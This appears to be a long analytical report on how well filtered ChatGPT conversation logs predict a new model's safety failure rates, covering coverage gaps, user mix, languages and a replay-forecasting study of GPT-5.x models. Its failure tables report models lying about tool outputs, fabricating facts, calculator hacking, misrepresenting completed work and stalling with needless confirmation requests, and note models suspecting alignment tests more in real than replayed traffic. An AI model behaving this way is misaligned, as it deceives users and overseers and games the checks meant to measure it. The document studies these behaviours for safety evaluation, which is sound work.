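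Age limits would cause no undercoverage if everyone obeyed them, because there would be no underage use to record. But a 15-year-old can give a false age, and their conversations may then enter the log as an adult's. The developer can't calculate a separate failure rate for underage users if it doesn't know they are in the log.

People who use the product can also be missing from the log because of privacy law. Google notes that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may give users the right to object to the processing of their personal data. European users may therefore be able to keep their conversations out of the log when people elsewhere cannot.

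### Conversations that do not belong

Removing employees' traffic reduces overcoverage, since OpenAI's staff are not a representative sample of its customers. Other conversations that may not belong in the sample are harder to find. GPT-5.2 misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and many of these came from people trying out the model. The 5.4% figure doesn't measure how common such people are, because it also includes school assignments and may miss subtler attempts to test the model.

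Whether to include customers who are only testing the model depends on what the evaluation measures. Someone who asks for a racist joke to see whether the model will refuse is a real customer, so the response counts if the evaluation covers everything the model writes. It counts for much less if the evaluation measures harm to people who came for help. An evaluator could report the failure rate with and without these conversations, provided that the method for identifying them does not depend on whether the model failed.

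Automated traffic raises a similar problem. Excluding API traffic removes the normal route for automated requests, but a person can also run a script through a consumer account, and Williams and colleagues do not describe a separate filter for this. Voice assistants add prompts that nobody meant to send. Google warns that Gemini can activate by accident when it hears a noise resembling "Hey Google", and the company uses transcripts of such recordings to reduce unintended activations. These accidental prompts would be overcoverage in a log of what people ask for.

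Duplicates need more care. If a fault stores the same turn twice, the second copy should be removed, but if 1,000 people each type "hello", those are 1,000 real uses. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of how to measure which sources AI search engines cite, points out that removing duplicates and weighting the remaining texts equally turns a distribution of events (every use counts) into a distribution of types (each distinct text counts once).

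Removing duplicate turns from a log can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a log of 1,000 turns contains 400 identical greetings, which the model handles well, and 600 different requests, of which it fails six. The failure rate is 0.6%. If the developer keeps only one of the greetings, the rate becomes six in 601, or 1.0%. The higher figure is the failure rate across distinct requests, and it overstates how often the model fails in use.

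### What removing personal details does to a prompt

Developers also change the conversations they keep. Before any evaluation, OpenAI's software removed identifiable information from the traffic that Williams and colleagues used. Anthropic states in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in users' chats.

Filtering can cause undercoverage if it removes whole conversations, and it would tend to remove the most personal ones. Obfuscation keeps the conversation but alters the prompt. If a user asks for the home address of a named woman and the software deletes her name, the replay can no longer properly test whether the new model would reveal the address. A request to insult a named colleague may also look milder once a placeholder replaces the name.

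GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 on representative prompts. The fabricated-facts category covers cases where a model presents information as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. OpenAI believes that its removal of personal details may cause false positives in this category, and that these may affect the two models differently.

OpenAI does not explain how this would happen. One possibility is that a user asks about a particular company, the software removes the company's name, and the model fills the gap with a plausible guess. The grader then finds a fabrication that the original prompt would not have caused. If GPT-5.5 guesses in these cases and GPT-5.4 replies with a clarifying question, GPT-5.5 will look less honest even if the two are equally honest with customers. Testing both models on the same log would not correct for this, because the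 error affects them differently.

False positives alone don't explain the forecast error for this category. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 127.2 fabrications per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate after release was 322.3. If removing details inflated the forecast, something else lowered it by more. The altered text may also have affected the grading of real responses, so the measured rate may be inaccurate too.

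A developer could test for the effect without using anyone's private data. It could write prompts with invented names and addresses, run each model on them before and after the software removes those details, and compare the results.

### Turns or people

Because Williams and colleagues sampled turns, each person counted in proportion to how many messages they sent.

Suppose 90 people send 10 turns each and 10 people send 200 each. The ten heavy users supply 2,000 of the 2,900 turns, or 69%. Suppose also that the model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns with the light users and once per 100,000 with the heavy users. The average over turns is

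(900 × 10 + 2,000 × 1) / 2,900 ≈ 3.8 per 100,000

and the average over people is

(90 × 10 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 9.1 per 100,000.

The average over turns is the share of the model's responses that fail. Multiplying it by the total number of turns gives the expected number of failures, which a developer needs to plan for incidents. The average over people is the failure rate to expect for a customer picked at random. It is more than twice as high because most customers are light users, for whom the model works less well. A developer who reported only the average over turns, 3.8, would mainly be describing the experience of ten people.

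Neither average gives the share of customers who will ever see a failure. As Martinez notes for citations, measuring the probability that a user has at least one exposure requires a unit that follows the user over time. If failures are independent, a light user's chance of seeing one over 10 turns is about 100 in 100,000, and a heavy user's chance over 200 turns is about 200 in 100,000. The heavy user is twice as likely to see a failure, even though the model fails one-tenth as often per turn for them. The average chance across all 100 people is about 110 in 100,000.

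A developer can calculate the average over people from a log of turns by weighting each turn by one divided by the number of turns its user sent. But the developer has to know who sent which turns, and OpenAI removes account-linked identifiers before evaluation. OpenAI could store each user's number of turns, perhaps rounded, before deleting the identifier. Even then, a family sharing an account would count as one person, and someone who used ChatGPT signed out in two browsers could count as two.

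## How adoption patterns skew measured safety

Filters remove conversations that customers have already had, but the log also lacks conversations that nobody started. Survey statisticians call it self-selection when people decide for themselves whether they appear in a data set. People self-select when they switch off data sharing, and also when they decide whether to use an AI model at all, what to ask it and when to give up on it.

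People's decisions about whether to use a chatbot and what to tell it are harder to study than a developer's filters. A developer that drops conversations with attachments can count them first, but a retired farmer who has never opened ChatGPT has no conversations to count. The logs also omit what users would never mention, such as the eating disorder of a student who uses ChatGPT every day for homework.

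A log can cover all current use of a model and still leave out people who don't use it. This omission matters when a developer wants to draw conclusions about next year's customers, or when a health service wants to know how the model would behave with all its patients.

### Who uses AI assistants

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people used it by August 2026.

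ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male. OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so it infers gender from first names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with a typically masculine or feminine name, the feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users with feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide by June 2026. They send clearly more messages than users with masculine names in Brazil and Poland, but usage in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali remains heavily skewed toward users with masculine names.

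People aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the ChatGPT messages from adults who had stated their age, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post about the Chatterji study. Orland's *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025), a news article, gives 46% as the share of users. Those two shares would differ if young people send more messages each than older users do.

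Another question in the blog post is whether young people are more willing to state their age. Suppose they sent only 35% of all messages, but 80% of their messages came from users who had stated their age, compared with 50% of everyone else's. They would still account for 46% of messages from users with a stated age.

OpenAI reports that people over 35 sent a 5% higher share of messages in mid-2026 than a year earlier, and that their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Under-35s still sent the most messages in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that 18- to 24-year-olds send the largest share of messages in India.

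Surveys of the public also reach people who don't use the product. A Pew Research Center survey of American adults in early 2025 found that a majority of those under 30 had used ChatGPT, with use rising at every level of education. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using some form of generative AI by late 2024. Chatterji and colleagues found that work use was more common among educated people in well-paid professions.

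By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But fast growth from a low base can still leave a country with little use. Haiti rose nine places in OpenAI's ranking of messages per person in early 2026, but only to 82nd. Over half of ChatGPT's active adult users now mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

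These figures describe ChatGPT, and other products may attract a different mix. The news site DESIblitz reported that use of Anthropic's models rose strongly with national income and was high in Singapore and Canada.

Each source leaves some people out. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the Chatterji study, describes the study's sample as 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists more exclusions for the company's monthly usage data.

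| Source | What it counts | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to July 2025 | Business plans, signed-out use, under-18s |
| OpenAI, monthly usage data | ChatGPT messages since July 2024 | Enterprise use, people who opted out of training, declared under-18s, deleted conversations, deactivated and banned accounts |
| OpenAI, language figures | Adults active on individual plans in the past week | Organisations' accounts, under-18s |
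| Bick and colleagues | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Over-64s, under-18s |
| Pew Research Center | American adults | Under-18s, people in other countries |

OpenAI's figures by age also leave out anyone who hasn't stated an age. For its figures by gender, OpenAI uses a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender.

The monthly usage data and the log behind the GPT-5.4 forecast both omit people who opted out of training, so a close match between the two would not be evidence about those people. Surveys avoid this problem, but asking people whether they have used ChatGPT doesn't measure how many messages they send.

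Some apparent changes in use may come from a change of method. Chatterji and colleagues sampled conversations and picked one message from each, while OpenAI samples messages directly for its monthly data. Long conversations therefore count for more in the monthly data, and OpenAI warns that some shares differ as a result.

### What people choose to ask

Two groups can use a model equally often and expose it to different risks. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a survey of about 650 people, reports a correlation of only 0.09 between education and overall chatbot use, but 0.18 between education and using a chatbot to write messages to other people. Both correlations are weak, but they show that a log can represent a group well for one task and badly for another. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* found that men were more likely than women to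 report using AI for coding or data analysis.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work grew over time from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. A log from the start of that period would overrepresent work requests relative to use at the end.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was personal in all four countries, and coursework was about as common as work. Health, religion, translation and earning money online were distinct local needs that standard topic lists fold into generic categories. A developer that checked only whether its log had the right share of "seeking information" could miss these differences. The donors were also self-selected, and people willing to share their chat histories may have less to hide than people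 who are not.

A technical filter can remove more data from some groups of users than from others because the groups use AI differently. Multimedia requests, which include making and analysing images, were 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in 2026 but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Some of these requests involve an uploaded file, so dropping conversations with attachments from a log probably removes a larger share of use in those two countries than it does overall.

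### People who leave

People who get a bad answer may stop using the model and so be missing from later logs. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a month. The model gives bad answers to one in 1,000 messages from 900 of these people and to one in 100 messages from the other 100. The average is 190 bad answers per 100,000 messages. At the end of the month, half of the people who got at least one bad answer leave for good.

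About 5% of the first group leave, compared with 32% of the second. Next month's log has 166 bad answers per 100,000, down 12%, even though the model hasn't changed. The log is accurate for the people who stayed, but a forecast of a new model's rate of bad answers based on it would be too low if the people who left came back to try the new model.

Refusals can also skew which topics appear in the traffic. Someone who is refused advice on how to come off a sedative safely may never ask again. If the next model gives dangerous advice about this, a replay of that traffic will contain fewer prompts that could reveal it. But refusals also drive away people who want help with fraud or harassment, so the remaining traffic could be either easier or harder for a new model to handle safely.

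When a user leaves, some records lose their past messages as well as their future ones. OpenAI's monthly usage data, for example, exclude everything from deactivated accounts. If an evaluation log followed the same rule, a person who closed their account after a terrible answer would also remove that answer from the log.

### When the mix of users changes

A change in the mix of users can change a model's average failure rate even if the rate stays the same for every group (a composition effect).

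In an invented example, a model fails 2 times per 100,000 responses for early adopters and 8 times per 100,000 for later adopters. Later adopters initially receive 10% of responses, so the average failure rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 per 100,000. When their share reaches 40%, the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The measured rate has risen by 69% even though the model has not changed.

The developer then builds a new model that fails 25% less often for both groups, at rates of 1.5 for early adopters and 6 for later adopters. When the old log, with 10% later adopters, is replayed, the new model's overall failure rate is 1.95, which correctly reflects a 25% improvement on its predecessor's 2.6. After release, with 40% later adopters, its rate is 3.3, so it looks worse than its predecessor.

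Reweighting real data can change an overall rate just as much. Martinez took published figures on how often a search engine showed an AI-generated answer for three sets of queries. Weighting the sets in two ways gave overall rates of 39.7% and 70.5%, although the rate for each set stayed the same.

If each group's failure rate stays the same, a changing mix of users can't raise the average failure rate by a larger factor than the growth in the fastest-growing group's share of use. The share of ChatGPT users with feminine names grew by a factor of 1.41 in 18 months, so that change alone could have raised the average failure rate by at most 41%. It would have risen that much only if every failure had involved users with feminine names. With failure rates of 2 for masculine names and 8 for feminine ones, the rise would be 21%.

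OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations that ended less than six weeks before the period it was compared with. The shares of large groups can't have changed much in that time, so broad shifts in users' age or gender probably explain little of the median error, a factor of 1.5. These shifts matter more for old archives such as WildChat.

Small groups can grow much faster. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, OpenAI found the largest percentage increases in Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. A million people are less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. Suppose a group's share of use grew from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the model failed 1,000 times per 100,000 with that group and 2 times per 100,000 with everyone else. The average failure rate would rise from about 3 to about 5 per 100,000. A gap that wide may be unlikely, but a developer entering a new market should check for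 it.

### Separating the model from the mix

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed a way to divide a change in an average into a part due to changed rates within groups and a part due to a changed mix. Let s₁ and s₂ be a group's share of use before and after, and r₁ and r₂ its failure rates. The total change is

Σ ½(s₁ + s₂)(r₂ − r₁) + Σ ½(r₁ + r₂)(s₂ − s₁)

where Σ means adding over all groups. The first sum multiplies each group's change in rate by its average share, and the second multiplies its change in share by its average rate. In the example, the rate rose from 2.6 to 3.3, a change of 0.7.

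| Group | Average share | Change in rate | Within-group part | Average rate | Change in share | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.375 | 1.75 | −0.3 | −0.525 |
| Later adopters | 0.25 | −2.0 | −0.500 | 7.00 | +0.3 | +2.100 |
| Total | | | −0.875 | | | +1.575 |

The better model lowered the rate by 0.875, and the new mix raised it by 1.575. Kitagawa's method gets these figures by averaging over the two possible orders of the changes, which avoids choosing one arbitrarily. Changing the model first gives −0.65 for the model and +1.35 for the mix, while changing the mix first gives −1.10 and +1.80.

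Rare failures make this hard in practice. With a random sample of a million responses from each period, the within-group part would have a standard error of about 0.93, which is larger than the improvement. Ten million responses from each would cut the standard error to 0.29, enough to show that the new model was better.

The developer also needs to know which group each response belongs to, so OpenAI would have to record something like the month of sign-up before removing account identifiers. Even with that record, users' behavior within a group changes over time. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If they moved on to harder tasks, the failure rate in their group could rise with no change in the model, and the rise would appear in the decomposition as a within-group change.

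If the old model is still available, a better comparison is to run both models on the same recent prompts. In the example, the old model would score 4.4 and the new one 3.3, which shows the 25% improvement. Martinez shows that if one system is better in every group, no set of group weights applied to both can reverse their order. If each model is better for some groups, the mix of groups can determine which one scores better overall.

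### Do early adopters make a model look safer?

The usage data don't include failure rates by group, so the invented example could have the direction of the skew wrong. Early adopters may be easier or harder for a model to handle safely than later users.

Early adopters could make a model look safer than it is if they know how to write clear requests and mostly want help with code or office work. Such requests give the model few opportunities to encourage a delusion or an unhealthy attachment. As personal use grew, the model would then face conversations that were rare in the earlier traffic.

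A user's skill affects harm more than it affects the misbehaviour rate. A false claim counts as misbehaviour even if the user spots it and ignores it, but a less experienced user might act on it. One group of users may therefore suffer far more harm than another with the same misbehaviour rate.

Early adopters could also make a model look too dangerous, because some people try a new product to see what they can make it do. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 31% of users reported playing or experimenting with AI models. Most of that is presumably harmless, but a few determined people can account for most cases of a rare failure. Suppose a model fails 200 times per 100,000 uses with people trying to provoke it and 2 times per 100,000 with everyone else. If the first group shrank from 5% of use to 1%, the average failure rate would fall from 11.9 to 4.0 per 100,000.

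A log of early customer traffic seems likely to overstate the rate of hateful and violent output, which people often set out to provoke, and to understate the rate of failures in personal conversations. A developer should therefore compare older and newer accounts separately for each category.

### Which languages a log contains

In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) measured language imbalance in 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of about a million conversations from the platform behind Chatbot Arena. English accounted for 458 of them, or 76.3%, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Eleven were in Chinese, 10 in Spanish and only one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

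The gap is too large to be due to chance. A simple random sample of 600 would have a 95% interval of about 73% to 80%. But Zahra and colleagues call their sample stratified without naming the strata. If they chose how many conversations to take in each language, the 76.3% would reflect that choice instead of the full data set.

Zahra and colleagues credit the comparison figure of 25.9% to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but their reference list instead cites Internet World Stats, which published the same figure for March 2020. They acknowledge that the language estimates are open to dispute, but argue that other sources would be unlikely to reverse the pattern.

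Internet users are a reasonable target population for asking whom an AI model might eventually serve, but a poor one for judging how well a log represents current customers, because many internet users don't use AI models or can't get a particular product. People may also write to a model in English when it isn't their first language.

ChatGPT's own users are a closer comparison group for an evaluation of ChatGPT. Over half of them mainly use a language other than English, so the LMSYS sample over-represents English by at least 26 percentage points relative to these users. That is about half the gap that Zahra and colleagues reported. This comparison is also imperfect, because the LMSYS figure counts conversations from an older and different service, while OpenAI counts users.

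The choice of target can matter as much as the imbalance. Suppose a model fails 3 times per 100,000 responses in English and 9 times per 100,000 in other languages.

| Population | Share in English | Average failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS sample | 76.3% | 4.4 |
| ChatGPT users, June 2026 | Under 50% | Over 6.0 |
| Internet users, 2020 estimate | 25.9% | 7.4 |

The audit didn't measure failure rates, so the size of any real bias is unknown.

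An evaluation set with the right share of each language could still be unrepresentative. Zahra and colleagues also examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and found 128 about Colombia. One contributor had written 117 of them, all asking when a municipality was founded, so counting questions by country made the test look more varied than it was. Similarly, one heavy user could write most of the Hindi messages in a customer log, and the Hindi share would then make the log look more varied than it is.

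Topic and language can also be linked. In the donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, people were less likely to use their country's dominant language when they combined a personal disclosure with a request. Such conversations made up a fifth or more of use by the end of the three years studied. A developer that tested only each country's dominant language would therefore miss a disproportionate share of them.

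## How well past conversations predict a new model's behaviour

The best evidence of how badly real logs mislead developers comes from forecasts that Williams and colleagues checked against new models' real traffic. Examples with invented failure rates can show only how this might happen.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The team forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by replaying prefixes from an older model's conversations through the newer model. The first two sets of forecasts were retrospective. The GPT-5.4 set is the strongest test because the team froze those forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

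Eleven of the 20 categories were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing a tool's output, claiming to have finished a task the model had not done, and "confirmation hacking", the team's term for asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the work.

### Which way each rate would move

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with challenging prompts, OpenAI's existing test built from old failures. In 13 cases, the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

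Those 13 cases come from all three pairs of releases. Only four are from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The replays got all four of those right, and the challenging prompts got two right.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. Every model passed every challenging prompt in that category, so the prompts predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. A test that no model fails can fairly be criticised for that, but without extremism the replays score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10, and the whole difference comes from two changes in the rate of violent wrongdoing. For the 14 smaller changes, the replays got eight directions right and the challenging prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

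### How close the forecasts came

The team measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. A forecast of 10 is off by a factor of 2 whether the observed rate is 5 or 20. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 across all 60 forecasts.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple rule that assumes the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give this rule a median error of 1.5, the same as the replays, and a correlation with the outcomes of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replays. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcomes, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next.

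The two methods made their mistakes in different places, as these GPT-5.4 rates per 100,000 responses show.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Forecast error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
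| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that GPT-5.2's rate alone could not have shown. But they missed the rise in calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

The registered test used a score called the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and K failures among N responses, it is

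−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. A forecast of half the observed rate q scores about 0.19q worse than a perfect one. The same twofold miss therefore counts a hundred times as much for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 responses as for one that occurs three times.

By this score, the replays beat the no-change rule in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. If neither method were better, the difference in each category would be equally likely to favour either one, so the team recalculated the average for every possible combination of reversed signs. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to the replays as the real result (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that replays beat the previous model's rates overall.

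The replays did worse on average, but the result looks closer to a tie than a loss because a few common failures dominate the average. The replays did much better on lying about tools and worse by about as much on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the replays.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replays came closer than the no-change rule in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to foresee these large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the no-change rule does poorly, because its predictions are off by at least that factor in every one.

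Before release, a developer can only identify the categories where the forecast differs from the current model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the rate was forecast to fall but rose.

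### Changes to the registered analysis

The team registered its first forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, keeping the same categories, scoring and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the validation outcomes until April 21.

The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but did not finish them before release. By April 20, customers had been using GPT-5.4 for about six weeks, long enough for its makers to hear about some of its faults. A general improvement to the simulator probably left little room to tune individual categories, but a forecast completed before release would be stronger evidence.

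After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the calculation that turned challenging-prompt results into rates, and fixing it made that rival method stronger. The other was a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which the team had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error made the no-change rule look far worse than it was. Correcting it accounts for the whole change in the comparison with the no-change rule between April and the final version.

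| Version | Wins against no-change rule | p | Wins against challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, which is a reason to trust the team's reporting. The replays did not convincingly beat the no-change rule in any version. Their advantage over challenging prompts is more plausible, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating the final p-value as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

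The challenging-prompt estimates were also a weak baseline. For each category, the team fitted a line relating test results to real failure rates, using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about once in 35,000 responses, and its audit of real traffic found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is thin, mainly the audit's detection of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

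### Changed prompts or an unrealistic replay

To separate errors due to changed prompts from errors due to an unrealistic replay, the team went back after release and replayed GPT-5.4's own prefixes through GPT-5.4. Only the changed prompts have to do with who and what is in the log. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

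The first ratio on the right compares replayed and live results for the same model on the same traffic. Apart from chance, it can differ from 1 only because the replay environment is unrealistic. The second ratio compares two replays of the same model, so it measures the effect of using older prefixes.

The two errors can offset each other. If the environment halves the measured failure rate and the older prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the true rate. This 25% error is smaller than the 50% error either cause would produce alone, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the old log resembled the new traffic.

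The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Older prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different sampling software from the live product, which it has since fixed.

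Even a small difference between the real and replayed environments can remove the situations that trigger a behaviour. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations but only 0.007% of replayed ones. A reply in the comments on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If a replay has fewer of these surprises, the model has less reason to suspect a test.

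The error from using older prefixes, a factor of 2.5, is still larger than the median error of the whole forecast. It reflects differences between the models as well as changes in customers, because prefixes from the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 logs can include each model's own earlier replies. If GPT-5.4 tends to steer conversations in new directions, the resulting differences would count as prefix error even if the same people had arrived with the same requests.

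A developer can remove some of the environment error by comparing the new model's replayed rate with the old model's replayed rate instead of its real rate. For harassment, the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 was 35% below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But GPT-5.2's replayed rate was only 37.6, so replay underestimated the rate for both models. Comparing the two replayed rates gives a fall of 3%, much closer to the real rise of 13%. This works only if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which is doubtful for behaviour such as calculator hacking that is much more common in one model than another.

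OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying GPT-5.5 traffic with both models. The replays suggested that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall but 40% more disallowed sexual content. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one or two apparent changes could easily be due to chance.

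OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic through GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2, mostly consistent with noise. This is good evidence that the simulation has improved for disallowed content. The test did not cover calculator hacking or fabricated facts, where the environment or the processing of prompts had seemed most likely to cause errors.

The evidence on work with tools comes from OpenAI employees' coding tasks. The model that simulates the tools could consult the original transcript, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services. A judge mistook the replay for the real transcript 11.6% of the time without any of these aids and 49.5% with all of them. GPT-5.4's replayed misalignment rates were also close to its real ones. The environment error therefore seems fixable, at least where the developer has records this complete.

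Blinded predictions have so far been tested on only one release. OpenAI made similar estimates before releasing GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the outcome.

### Swapping in a public log

Williams and colleagues tested how much the frame matters by replacing it and keeping the rest of the method the same. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the same production rates as before.

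Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. WildChat also predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using conversations that were about two years old, from people who had agreed to make them public, reduced accuracy only modestly. A fairly poor sampling frame can apparently still give a rough idea of how common an ordinary chat failure will be.

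Replacing private traffic with WildChat also changed how the team sampled. The team drew individual user messages from private traffic, which made long conversations more likely to be selected, but drew whole conversations from WildChat and replayed only the last response in each. Some of the extra error could come from this change in sampling rather than from differences in users or dates.

WildChat did much worse on failures tied to tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll, who also tested GPT-5 and an older model called o3, picked out six such categories:

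- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- fabricated facts
- concealed uncertainty
- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background

Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat's short chats contain few long tasks with tools, so they give a model few opportunities to fail in these ways.

The figure of 37 probably reflects a few very large errors. In the main study, which left out the two older models, WildChat's average error across all misalignment categories was only 2.5. WildChat even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. The overall pattern still makes sense, but averaging over all categories hides it.

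### What a matching forecast leaves untested

All of these comparisons use the filtered ChatGPT log as the ground truth. The forecast and the outcome went through the same filters, so comparing them cannot show how the model behaves in the conversations the filters remove.

Let F be the forecast. As in the bias formula, the log covers a share f of all use, and the failure rates inside and outside it are C and U. The difference between the true rate T and the forecast is

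T − F = (C − F) + (1 − f)(U − C)

Validation measures C − F. The second term is the coverage bias, and neither log contains any information about U.

The study's forecast for lying about tools was one of its best, at 198.2 per 100,000 against an observed 206.8. Suppose, for illustration, that conversations with attachments make up 30% of ChatGPT use and that GPT-5.4 lies about its tools twice as often in them as in other conversations. The true rate would be 0.7 × 206.8 + 0.3 × 413.6, or about 269 per 100,000. The forecast would then be 26% too low, but the validation would still show it as only 4% too low, because it compares the forecast with 206.8.

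Repeating the exercise with more releases would not show whether the forecasts hold for people whose conversations never enter either log. Ten accurate forecasts in a row would be good evidence only that filtered traffic predicts filtered traffic. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol again used only conversations from people who share their data, and it left out conversations with images or other media.

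The WildChat test has the same limit. A public data set scores better the more closely it resembles OpenAI's filtered log, which excludes people who opted out. A data set that better represented all ChatGPT users, including those people, could therefore score worse than one that excluded them.

If a new model attracts people who had never used ChatGPT and who share their data, they will be missing from the old log but present in the new one, so their effect will appear as prefix error after release. Only people and uses missing from both logs will go undetected.

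Grading errors can go unnoticed in a similar way. The team used GPT-5 Thinking to grade both the replays and the real traffic, so any failure it cannot recognise is missing from both counts. People could find such failures by checking a sample of the responses.

### When a new model attracts new uses

A more capable model can change what people ask for. If a new model could do a small firm's bookkeeping, the firm's owner might start giving it invoices and tax records that nobody had thought worth showing to the old model. The old model's log would contain few prefixes of this kind, however carefully the developer sampled it.

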